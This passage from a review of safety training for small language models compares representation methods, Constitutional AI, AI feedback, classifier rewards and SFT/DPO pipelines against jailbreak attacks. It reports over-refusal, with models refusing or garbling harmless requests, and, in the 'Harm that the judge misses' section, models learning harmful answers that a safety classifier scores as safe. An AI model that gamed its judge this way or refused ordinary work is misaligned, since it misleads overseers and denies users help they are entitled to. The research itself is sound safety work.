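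Using all six configurations mattered because the ranking of RepBend and circuit breakers depended on the configuration. In one, the embedding attack succeeded on 20 per cent of requests against RepBend and 2 per cent against circuit breakers. In another, it succeeded on 2 per cent against RepBend and 12 per cent against circuit breakers.

To find out which parts of the loss matter, the researchers added them one at a time. These are embedding-attack results with the StrongREJECT judge:

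| Parts of the loss | ASR |
|---|---|
| Preserve harmless vectors, move harmful ones | 22.0% |
| Also gather harmful vectors | 7.3% |
| Also separate harmless from harmful | 12.2% |
| Also use hard negatives | 4.9% |

Gathering the harmful vectors gave the largest gain. The version with that step has nearly the same terms as RepBend, which scored 39.0 per cent, so the margin and the different distance measure probably account for much of the difference between their scores. There is less evidence that the triplet loss's main novelty, the term that separates harmless from harmful vectors, helps. Adding it made the embedding attack succeed on two more requests out of 41 and ordinary GCG succeed slightly less often. Simko and colleagues also tested translated and randomly capitalised versions of harmful texts. With the separation term, training moved the vectors of these texts slightly more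 consistently, but the test did not measure whether the answers became safer.

The triplet loss hardly affected the Llama model's general ability. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4 to 74.3 per cent, or to 74.9 per cent with hard negatives. Its MMLU accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. RepBend lowered the GSM8K score to 49.1 per cent.

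Safety improved much less on Mistral than on Llama. With the StrongREJECT judge, the embedding attack still succeeded on 34.1 per cent of requests after triplet training, compared with 41.5 per cent for circuit breakers and 92.7 per cent for the original model. With HarmBench's judge, it succeeded on 97.6 per cent after triplet training and 85.4 per cent with circuit breakers. The researchers had kept the settings from Llama, including margins of 500 and 1,500, although suitable margins depend on the scale of the model's vectors. A model with 1 or 3 billion parameters has fewer layers and different vectors, so a developer would have to choose the layers and margins again, and these results alone give little reason to expect the figures achieved on Llama.

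Hu and colleagues provide a rough comparison of the two families on instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 4.6 per cent for circuit breakers and 2.9 per cent for AW-DPO, but circuit breakers did better on translated requests, at 7.5 per cent against 9.1 per cent.

### Breaking down instead of refusing

A low ASR after representation training may mean that the model writes nonsense when it detects harm. Simko and colleagues say they want the model to "break" on harmful prompts. For the version with hard negatives, HarmBench's judge counts 31 of 41 embedding attacks as successful, while StrongREJECT's counts 2. The researchers explain that HarmBench's judge often decides from the first few words, even if the rest is incoherent. Many of these answers therefore seem to begin by complying and then turn into nonsense.

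Incoherent output may be enough to stop an attacker. An embedding attack tries to force the model to open with agreement, so the model may never begin a refusal. If its output becomes incoherent after "Sure, here is how", the attacker still gets nothing useful.

When the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, a garbled reply is worse for an ordinary user than a refusal. Someone who asks how to stop a flatmate reading their messages can rephrase the question after a refusal, but if the reply is a string of broken syllables, they can't tell what went wrong and may conclude that the app is faulty. RepBend can cause this even on harmless topics. On a GSM8K problem about counting insects in a garden, the RepBend version of Llama began a correct calculation and then repeated fragments of words. Its score for written answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from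 46.4 to 2.1 per cent. Counting refusal phrases would not detect such failures.

The triplet loss largely avoids this damage on general tests, and gathering the harmful vectors in one place should encourage a uniform reply, such as a warning, but the loss doesn't specify what that reply should be. The harmless training data are ordinary conversations that are easy to tell from harmful requests, so they offer little practice with questions such as the one about protecting messages. XSTest would be a suitable check if people sorted the replies into answers, refusals and nonsense. A developer could also add SFT on refusals to give the model a sensible fallback reply.

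### Contrast before safety training

Contrast can also target over-refusal directly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the matrix K, which measures how far a training step on one request changes the answers to another. The paper estimates K during ordinary safety SFT for harmful requests, harmless ones with alarming words, and normal ones. K stayed high between harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes throughout training. SFT taught the model to refuse, but not to process the two kinds of request differently.

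The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, gained the least from SFT on 1,000 refusals. Afterwards it resisted about 75 per cent of harmful requests, while the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, resisted over 90 per cent. All three refused more than 20 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. For part of the training, the small model's probability of refusing an ordinary request about hurricanes also rose to about 10 per cent.

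Their remedy adds a training stage before SFT that uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, without responses. At one intermediate layer, a contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups. It gives the most weight to the pairs that the model separates worst. The later layers stay frozen during this stage, and ordinary safety SFT follows. If the first stage has separated the two flatmate questions, learning to refuse the harmful one should have less effect on how the model answers the harmless one.

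A mathematical result connects the vectors to K. With the later layers frozen, and under several simplifying assumptions, the size of K obeys:

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h′ᵀQh + Δ

The vectors h′ and h belong to the two prompts, c is a constant, Q is a matrix that weights the vectors' similarity, and Δ is a small error. Pushing the vectors apart lowers the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on K. But K may already be well below that bound, so lowering the bound need not change K. The argument makes the method plausible, but only experiments can show how well it works.

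Lu and colleagues report less over-refusal across several benchmarks, with safety preserved and little loss of general ability. The XSTest results call for caution because the benchmark's harmless prompts appear in both training and testing. The comparison with a model that received the same prompts during SFT is fairer. CoCoNot, with 379 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, is a better test of whether the model can tell the two apart on new prompts.

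## Experiments with AI feedback

Anthropic introduced AI feedback for safety training in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a procedure in which a model criticises, rewrites and judges its own answers. The largest model Anthropic used had 52 billion parameters. Smaller models do some of these tasks badly, so in later experiments another model often does at least one of them.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

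Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Instead of labels they wrote short principles, the "constitution", with 16 for each of two stages. They started from a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, so it would probably answer the flatmate question. The first stage produces safe instruction pairs:

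1. The helpful model answers a harmful request.
2. A prompt asks the same model to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle. It might write that reading the flatmate's messages invades her privacy.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm. It goes through steps 2 and 3 four times.
4. A pre-trained model learns from the requests and the revised answers through SFT. The researchers mixed in ordinary requests with helpful answers.

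The second stage adds AI feedback:

5. The model from step 4 writes two answers to each harmful request.
6. A feedback model reads both answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label.
7. A preference model learns to score answers from 182,831 of these comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
8. The model from step 4 goes through reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as its reward.

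Crowdworkers then talked to two models at a time and chose the better response. After the first stage, the model was less harmful than the helpful model but more harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. After the second stage, it was less harmful than both. The comparison somewhat favours Constitutional AI because workers were told to prefer the response that explained its objection when two were equally harmless, whereas the older human labels had rewarded evasive replies.

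When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, the probabilities used as labels in step 6 came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained model gave extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.99 trains the preference model toward a score gap of ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 between two answers, while a label of 0.6 trains it toward a gap of only 0.4.

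Training for too long also made the model respond harshly or add comforting phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. The preference model evidently scored such phrases highly, whether or not they suited the conversation.

### Which steps need a capable model

SFT and reinforcement learning can run on a model of any size, but critique, revision and judging depend on the model's existing capabilities. Bai and colleagues tested judging on 438 pairs of responses. Larger models chose the better response more often, and their accuracy improved more when they wrote out their reasoning first. Critiquing an answer before revising it, by contrast, made small models' revisions less harmful but made hardly any difference for large models. Even the 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, so a critique apparently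 doesn't have to be accurate to help.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested how a model's size affects its judgements by asking three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 which of two summaries was better. The largest agreed with people 78.0 per cent of the time, the middle one 73.8 per cent and the smallest 62.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Smaller models also had a stronger position bias, meaning that their choice depended more on which summary came first. The researchers reduced this bias by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

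A small model also needs supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a refusal that the model never writes. Bai and colleagues similarly start with SFT because it moves the model towards harmless responses, leaving it less to discover by sampling.

### A replication with Llama 3 8B

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried a version of the procedure on Llama 3 8B. Zhang first trained the model to follow instructions, using answers written by GPT-4. The model then answered harmful questions, criticised its answers and revised them, which produced 10,000 examples for SFT. After this fine-tuning, the model wrote two answers to each question, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful one. Zhang used 5,000 of these pairs for DPO, which replaced the procedure's preference model and reinforcement learning.

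HEx-PHI is a collection of harmful requests. In MT-Bench, a judge model rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Test | Instruction-tuned | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, HEx-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The attack success rate fell by 29 points, but the model still complied with two in five harmful requests. Zhang did not test the model between the stages, so the fall could have come from the model's own revisions, from GPT-4o's choices or from both.

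The final model also ended some answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day, with smiley faces. This fault may be linked to the loss of helpfulness, most of which occurred in the second turn of conversation. A repetitive first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second, so the repetition could build up. A simpler explanation for the loss is that Zhang's training data, as the paper describes them, contained only harmful questions after the initial instruction tuning, whereas Bai and colleagues included ordinary requests in both stages.

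Zhang blames the repetition on the self-written revisions, many of which contained rows of emojis. Zhang argues that an 8-billion-parameter model learns to imitate such noise because it cannot distinguish it from meaningful text, while a 52-billion-parameter model can, and concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The emojis are a plausible cause, but the conclusion about size goes well beyond the evidence. Zhang did not train a model on cleaned revisions or test a larger model. Anthropic's model had also learned from human feedback before it revised anything, while Zhang's had only imitated GPT-4, so the revisions from Zhang's model could have been worse for reasons other than size.

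*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a student report by Zhang for a Stanford course, tried to prevent collapse by cleaning the training data. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, repeated sentences and unfinished endings from the revisions, and later from the answer pairs, with instructions to keep every refusal a refusal. The report calls the resulting training "collapse-free", but its evidence consists of training curves. During DPO, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 31.6 to 67.6 per cent, and the gap between preferred and rejected answers widened.

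Those curves measure only how well the model separates two given answers, and DPO can widen that separation while the model's own output gets worse. The report notes that its curves match the healthy part of those from the run that ended in repetition. The student prepared tests for ASR, MT-Bench and repetition but gives no results, and did not train a comparison model on uncleaned data. Poor self-generated data is therefore a reasonable but untested explanation. Two runs with the same settings, one on the original revisions and one on the cleaned ones, would test it. Counting looped endings after each stage would show whether the fault appears after SFT, as the emoji explanation implies, or only after DPO.

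### Self-critique in four models

Zhang used only one model. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, compared self-critique in four:

- Llama 3.1 8B
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B
- Gemma 2 9B
- Qwen2.5 7B

The models' existing refusals were first removed by "abliteration", which suppresses a single direction in the activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests from HarmBench, criticised its answers and rewrote them once.

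The two Llama-based models reduced harm the most, and the reasoning model gave no harmful revisions in several of the six harm categories. Gemma and Qwen improved little, usually because their critiques did not identify the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. When Llama 3.1 failed, it had often identified the harm but only added a warning and left the dangerous content in place. SFT on such revisions would teach the model to begin harmful answers with a warning, and judges sometimes overlook the harm in such answers.

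Abliteration may explain part of the difference between model families. It lowered Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgements from 73.7 to 53.7 per cent, close to guessing, while the scores of the Llama-based models fell by less than a point. Afterwards, Qwen nearly always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong. Yet its accuracy in recognising offensive content on a multiple-choice test hardly changed (74.0 per cent before, 74.1 after). Qwen may therefore have kept its knowledge of harm but lost the ability to use it in an open critique. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model might do better.

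Chacón Menke and Tan did not train any model on the revisions, so their results cannot show whether doing so would make a model safer, cause repetition or increase over-refusal. Self-critique could still be a source of training data despite a high failure rate. If a classifier discarded every harmful revision and 40 per cent remained, 25,000 requests would give 10,000 pairs. But these pairs would mainly cover topics on which the model already detects harm.

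### Pairs from contrasting prompts

One way to avoid relying on a weak judge is to produce pairs whose labels are known in advance. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives the model two nearly identical versions of each prompt. For the flatmate question, one version would ask for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. The answer to the first version is automatically labelled as the better one. These pairs are used to train a preference model, which then guides reinforcement learning as in Constitutional AI.

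Yang and colleagues compared this with AI feedback in which the model judged two answers to the same prompt. They used both methods to align a pre-trained LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, with data from either that model or one with 30 billion parameters. The table shows how often the resulting preference models agreed with people about which of two answers was more harmless.

| Model that produced the data | Judging its own answers | Contrasting prompts |
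|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA 30B | 45.7% | 55.9% |

The first method scored 35.6 per cent, which is worse than guessing, and reversing all its choices would have given 64.4 per cent. Random errors would have pulled the score towards 50 per cent, so the small judge's errors must have been systematic. Bai and colleagues also found that judges needed well over 10 billion parameters, and worked examples in the prompt, to beat chance on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues gave no worked examples in this comparison and used models without instruction tuning, so a current small chat model might judge better.

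In a further test, the researchers kept the answers from the contrasting prompts but had the model relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the automatic, prompt-based labels to the one trained on the new labels 86.0 per cent of the time when LLaMA 7B generated the data, and 54.6 per cent when LLaMA 30B did. The smaller model could evidently write harmless and harmful answers on demand but could not reliably distinguish between them afterwards.

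Contrasting prompts produce some wrong labels too. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand the instruction or, by chance, write the worse answer to the better prompt. It therefore uses the contrasting prompts again to score the answers. The preference model's agreement rate of only 52.4 per cent supports the objection. The reinforcement learning may also add less to safety than the comparison with self-judging suggests. Human raters found the responses after reinforcement learning about as harmless as those after SFT on the better answers alone when the data came from LLaMA 7B, and slightly more harmless when it came from LLaMA 30B. GPT-4 clearly preferred the responses after reinforcement learning in both cases.

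### A larger judge, or a larger teacher

The other remedy is to use a stronger model as the judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues used the largest PaLM 2 model to label pairs of responses and trained the smallest one, whose parameter count Google has not published. Human raters judged 64 per cent of the small model's responses harmless before reinforcement learning. The share rose to 76 per cent when it was trained with human labels and to 88 per cent when it was trained with AI labels instead.

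The judge agreed with the human labels on only about 70 per cent of the harmlessness pairs, so it did not achieve this by copying people's opinions exactly. Its labels may have been more consistent than labels from many different people, which would fit Lambert's view that AI preferences have less noise and more bias. The model could also have raised its harmlessness score by refusing more often, because a measure of harmlessness alone does not penalise needless refusals. The 64 per cent baseline was instruction-tuned but not trained on safe answers, so the comparison does not show what AI feedback adds to safe instruction pairs.

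Lee, Phatale and colleagues also used the smallest model as the judge. People preferred summaries from the model trained on its feedback to those of the SFT model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent when the largest model judged. Scoring each answer directly during training, without a separate preference model, raised the rate to 74 per cent. Direct scoring avoids a problem with preference models, which learn from the starting model's answers and become less reliable as the answers change. But the researchers tested small judges only on summaries and helpful dialogue, not on harm.

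Better prompting can improve a weak judge. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) has a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer the user's request, criticise the other answers using its own as a reference, and then choose between them. With this method, a general principle such as "best for humanity" was enough to produce useful labels. For harmful requests, the method relies on the judge's own answer being safe, as it usually would be for a safety-trained chat model.

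A stronger model could also write the answers instead of judging them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many developers used GPT-3.5's answers for SFT and then GPT-4's preferences for further training. An improvement in the second step might then come from replacing a weak source with a strong one. They tested this on models with 7 billion parameters and more, using DPO for the feedback step:

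- After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, GPT-4's feedback generally raised the models' scores substantially, by more than 10 points in some cases.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers, without any feedback, matched or beat that result for every model.
- After SFT on GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing.

GPT-4 also graded the final test, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the weak models' samples contained too few good answers. A judge can only choose among the answers it sees, so a model trained on even a perfect judge's choices may still write worse answers than a strong teacher would.

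The experiment covered ordinary instructions, and its result may not hold for safety training. A refusal is easy to write, so a small model may already produce good ones that need only reinforcement. A helpful answer to a harmless request that looks harmful takes more skill, so a strong teacher could help more there. Still, the criticism applies to the experiments by Zhang and by Lee, Phatale and colleagues. Both used a much larger judge, and neither trained a model by SFT on that judge's own answers to the same harmful requests.

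### Safety classifiers as rewards below 5 billion parameters

In 2025 and 2026, several teams replaced the preference model with a ready-made safety classifier or a general judge model and trained small models directly on its scores. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B this way with a variant of GRPO. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe because such groups give GRPO no training signal. This also removed the prompts on which the model always failed, where it most needed training.

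*CHASE* (2026) fills this gap with SFT. GRPO first teaches the model to refuse some jailbreaks some of the time. The team then samples more responses to each jailbreak, keeps the best confirmed refusal and fine-tunes the model on it. If no sample is a refusal, another model supplies one. The fine-tuning data is one-third refusals of jailbreaks, one-third refusals of plain harmful requests and one-third helpful answers to ordinary requests. According to *CHASE*, the helpful answers were needed to prevent over-refusal during SFT but not during GRPO.

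Safety classifiers pose a different problem on harmless requests, because a refusal is always safe. Suppose a classifier gives a refusal of the harmless flatmate question 0.9 and a helpful answer 0.8. Training would then favour the refusal. *InvThink* (2025) tests a reward that subtracts 0.3 whenever the model refuses a request that the judge considers safe:

r = R_safety − 0.3 · I(refusal of a safe request)

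The refusal now scores 0.6, below the helpful answer. The penalty works only if the judge classifies the request as harmless. If the words "flatmate" and "private messages" also lead the judge to classify it as harmful, the refusal keeps its score of 0.9.

Rewarding helpfulness directly is another option. *AlphaAlign* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B and found a helpfulness reward crucial for keeping their general abilities. With this reward, scores on three general tests changed by −0.1, +6.7 and +4.4 points for the Qwen model, and by −2.1, +10.0 and −8.3 points for the Llama model. The Llama model's average barely changed, so a developer who checked only the average could miss the 8.3-point drop.

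The better training algorithm for one model may not be the better one for another, so a developer of a 3-billion-parameter model would have to try both GRPO and DPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, using either GRPO or a form of DPO that keeps collecting new responses. On Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO's rewards fluctuated strongly, and the automated attack PAIR succeeded on 15.0 per cent of requests after GRPO training, compared with 7.2 per cent after DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO was slightly better against PAIR and much better against the attack GCG, which succeeded on 9.4 per cent of requests after GRPO and 24.4 per cent after DPO.

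### Harm that the judge misses

A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to write harmful answers that the judge rates as safe. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their judge, a commercial classifier called Jev, returns the probability p that a response is harmful, and the basic reward on harmful requests was 1 − p. On harmless requests, the reward was higher if the model did not refuse.

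Before training, the researchers compared the judge, Jev, with human labels. It labelled 30 of 267 harmful responses harmless with at least 93 per cent confidence, but never labelled a harmless response harmful that confidently. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger judge would therefore never check those 30. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of them with high confidence, compared with about 3 expected if the two models' errors were independent, and WildGuard missed 16. A newer version of Jev still had 29 such misses. Raising the confidence threshold to 99 per cent cut the misses from 11.2 to 1.9 per cent of harmful responses, but the stronger judge then had to check 63 per cent of all responses.

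The researchers tracked both the share and the amount of harm the judge missed during training. The share can rise even while the amount falls. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 responses are harmful before training and the judge confidently misses 2 of them. After training, only 3 are harmful and it misses 1. The number of missed responses has halved, but their share of all harmful responses has risen from 10 to 33 per cent because training reduced the harm the judge catches faster than the harm it misses.

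This was the usual pattern when the reward was 1 − p. According to a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, missed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly so in 7. But missed harm rose significantly in both runs, on Llama, where the judge's probability was converted to a yes-or-no reward (1 for any p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise).

GRPO's scaling may be one reason. For example, if a group has seven refusals with rewards of 0.99 and one harmful answer that the judge mistakenly gives 0.95, the harmful answer's advantage is about −2.6, because GRPO magnifies small differences. A yes-or-no reward would give all eight responses 1, so training would not discourage the harmful answer. The magnification makes GRPO sensitive to noise, but it can help when the judge scores refusals slightly higher. If the judge scores the harmful answer slightly higher, training reinforces that answer instead.

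Combined with a helpfulness score on harmless requests, the probability reward lowered Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench from 28.7 to at most 3.3 per cent. HarmBench's own classifier, not the judge that supplied the reward, measured this.

However, Qwen3Guard is an imperfect guide to hidden harm. Human annotators labelled 200 responses from the end of training. Among the responses that Jev had passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, they judged only 13.3 per cent harmful. The trend in "missed harm" may therefore partly reflect changes in harmless answers that Qwen3Guard flags. The annotators also found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini, the stronger judge in some of the runs, caught none of them, and no other general-purpose model that the researchers tested caught more than one.

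These overlaps weaken a common defence of safety training with a classifier, which is that the gains also appear under other judges. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge and found that 8 of 11 measures improved under WildGuard. It also reports gains under two other judges and on tests with predefined labels. These results are good evidence that the model did not merely exploit one classifier's quirks, but weaker evidence that harm fell by as much as the scores suggest, because judges from different developers can miss the same answers. Human labels on a sample of the answers that the judge passed would test this directly, and a small team could label 200.

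## Comparisons and combined pipelines

Every training stage takes computing time and may cause needless refusals, so developers who combine techniques need to know what each one adds. That depends on what the other stages have already taught the model. In an invented example, an instruction-tuned model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 60 per cent. Technique A alone lowers it to 20 per cent, technique B alone to 30 per cent, and the two together to 15 per cent. B therefore lowers the ASR by 30 percentage points on its own, but by only 5 when added to A.

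| Technique | Fall in ASR if added first | Fall if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 points (60 to 20) | 15 points (30 to 15) | 27.5 points |
| B | 30 points (60 to 30) | 5 points (20 to 15) | 17.5 points |

Game theorists call the average over all orders the Shapley value, and "contribution" here means this average unless the order is stated. The two averages add up to 45 points, the whole fall from 60 to 15 per cent. For a developer who already uses A, the relevant figure is the 5 points that B would add.

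The second technique added has fewer failures left to correct, so its smaller effect doesn't prove that the two overlap. Alone, A removes two thirds of the harmful answers and B removes half. If each removed the same share when combined, the ASR would fall from 60 per cent to 60 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 10 per cent. The invented model's ASR with both is 15 per cent, so A and B partly correct the same failures.

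### The eight-arm experiment

With three techniques, each either present or absent, a researcher has to train 2³ = 8 versions of the model, or arms: one with no technique, three with one, three with two, and one with all three. Write v for the ASR of an arm, S for SFT on safe pairs, C for a contrastive objective and F for AI feedback. The contribution of SFT is then:

⅓[v(none) − v(S)] + ⅙[v(C) − v(SC)] + ⅙[v(F) − v(SF)] + ⅓[v(CF) − v(SCF)]

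The weights come from the six possible orders. SFT is first in two, last in two, and second in the other two, once after C and once after F. The same formula works for over-refusal, where a negative result means the technique added needless refusals.

The techniques must not overlap, as C and F would in DPO on judge-labelled pairs. The researcher could instead use human-labelled pairs for C and reinforcement learning with a judge for F. All arms need the same starting model, the same requests and similar amounts of training. Extra training can change the ASR without any safety data, as it did for the 3-billion-parameter model in *Self-Mined Hardness*, so the arm with no technique should get the same number of updates on harmless text. The formula also ignores the order of training. Reinforcement learning may work after SFT and fail before it, and testing both orders requires more arms.

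Measuring a small contribution requires a large test set. With 200 independent requests per arm, the standard error of the difference between rates of 20 and 15 per cent is 3.8 points, so chance could easily produce that 5-point difference. The difference would reach twice its standard error with about 460 requests per arm. Each arm also needs several training runs to average out random variation between runs.

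No published study appears to combine all three techniques in a small model and measure each one's contribution separately. The replication of Constitutional AI on Llama 3 8B, for example, tested the model only before the first stage and after the second. Other researchers have trained the same model with several of the eight possible combinations of these techniques, though seldom with equal data and computing time.

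### SFT and DPO on the same model

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, compared four versions of OPT-350M, a pre-trained model with 350 million parameters: the original model, and models trained with SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT and DPO together. The training data were Anthropic's roughly 160,000 pairs of better and worse responses. SFT used only the better response in each pair, while DPO used both. Pant then tested each model on 50 prompts from the harmlessness part of the dataset and 50 from the helpfulness part. A reward model scored the responses, and Pant chose the score cut-offs for "harmless" and "helpful" by inspecting examples.

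| Training | Harmless responses | Helpful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

Averaged over the two orders, SFT raised harmlessness by 7 points and DPO lowered it by 5; SFT raised helpfulness by 27 points and DPO by 17. SFT alone gave two more harmless responses out of 50 than the combination did, although Pant's abstract states that the combination beat the other models on every metric. Chance could explain all the differences in harmlessness. The gains in helpfulness are much larger, as expected when a model trained only to continue text first sees examples of good answers.

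The comparison also favours SFT, which ran for two epochs (passes through the data), while DPO ran for one and used LoRA to save memory. The combined model received both kinds of training. Pant selected the harmful prompts by searching for "kill", "murder" or "rape", so some may have been harmless. Pant also did not measure over-refusal.

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Safe at the Margins*, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 adapted to South-East Asian languages. They wanted the model to stop producing toxic text in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They built the prompts by inserting posts from Singaporean forums into 21 templates. For unsafe prompts, the preferred response was a refusal written by GPT-4o, and the rejected response was the model's own unsafe answer. For harmless prompts, the training data contained only the model's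 own answer.

Standard DPO requires paired responses, so only SFT and KTO, which uses a separate label for each response, could use the harmless prompts. The test used 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 harmless prompts. A Singlish classifier flagged toxic responses, and a second classifier, supplemented by a list of stock phrases, detected refusals.

| Training | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
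|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

DPO made the model refuse over two thirds of harmless prompts, but the last row is evidence that the data caused this rather than the method. When Lim and colleagues used KTO with only the unsafe prompts, the model refused 30.6 per cent of harmless requests, more than it did with DPO after SFT. Restoring the harmless prompts reduced this to 1.0 per cent. DPO might improve as much if its data included harmless prompts with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal, but they did not try this.

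Preference training had little left to correct after SFT. It reduced the toxicity rate by at most 1.7 points, whereas DPO alone reduced it by 43.1 points. These small gains are hard to interpret because the two classifiers give conflicting results. After SFT, the model refused 98.5 per cent of unsafe prompts, yet 9.8 per cent of its responses were classified as toxic. At least 8.3 per cent were therefore classified as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because they repeated an offensive word while declining. Lim and colleagues' headline claim of a 99 per cent reduction in toxicity seems to refer to the fall in non-refusals from 90.7 to 0.4 per cent, whereas the toxicity rate itself fell by about 83 per cent.

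*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) compared SFT and DPO on equal amounts of data and found a lower ASR after SFT but far less over-refusal after DPO. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, ASR was 1.5 per cent after SFT and 18.0 per cent after DPO, while over-refusal was 66.8 per cent after SFT and 5.6 per cent after DPO. In the Singlish experiment, however, DPO was the technique that caused over-refusal, so the choice of loss alone does not determine which model will refuse too much.

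### DPO after SFT in five Arabic-capable models

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, asked whether DPO improves models that have already had SFT. They tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts written by people. SFT on refusals alone made all five refuse more than 80 per cent of harmless prompts within 30 training steps. The researchers therefore mixed refusals with helpful answers and searched for a good ratio for each model, preferring settings at which the model refused at least 90 per cent of harmful prompts.

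The next stage was DPO on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. In the version below, each harmless pair had a helpful answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the rejected one. Each cell gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then on harmless ones.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1% / 9.5% | 92.8% / 22.6% | 86.1% / 17.9% |
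| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% / 8.3% | 92.4% / 18.6% | 89.5% / 13.7% |
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% / 19.4% | 92.3% / 16.5% | 88.1% / 16.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% / 10.6% | 92.8% / 22.0% | 96.2% / 31.3% |

After SFT, the fifth model, Fanar 9B, went from 74.7 to 90.0 per cent on the first measure and from 28.8 to 14.0 per cent on the second. The model has no directly measured result for this version of DPO.

DPO made both Qwen models refuse fewer harmless prompts, but also fewer harmful ones. A crude alternative is to choose at random between the original model and the SFT model for each request. If the odds were set to match DPO's over-refusal rate, this method would refuse 85.0 per cent of harmful prompts with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, only about one point fewer than DPO. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen it would refuse 81.7 per cent, nearly eight points fewer than DPO. So DPO clearly improved the larger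 model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but hardly improved the smaller one's.

DPO lowered ALLaM's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 4.2 percentage points and its over-refusal rate by only 0.2 points. Changing the SFT mixture worked much better. When Zbib and colleagues cut the share of refusals in ALLaM's SFT data from 30 to 5 per cent, over-refusal fell from 28.1 to 17.7 per cent, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 94.7 to 92.4 per cent. It makes sense to adjust the mixture before adding another training stage.

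The DPO results come from single runs, and training can vary widely between runs. In two Llama runs with another version of DPO, the models refused 29.5 and 74.8 per cent of harmless prompts. The runs differed in the intended order of examples, but this may not have caused the gap, because the software reshuffled the examples anyway. Zbib and colleagues also did not fully equalise the amount of training or test DPO alone, and they measured refusal rather than ASR. Of 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals, human reviewers found that 25 were harmful and most of the rest were partial refusals or confused answers.

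### Reinforcement learning on the same prompts
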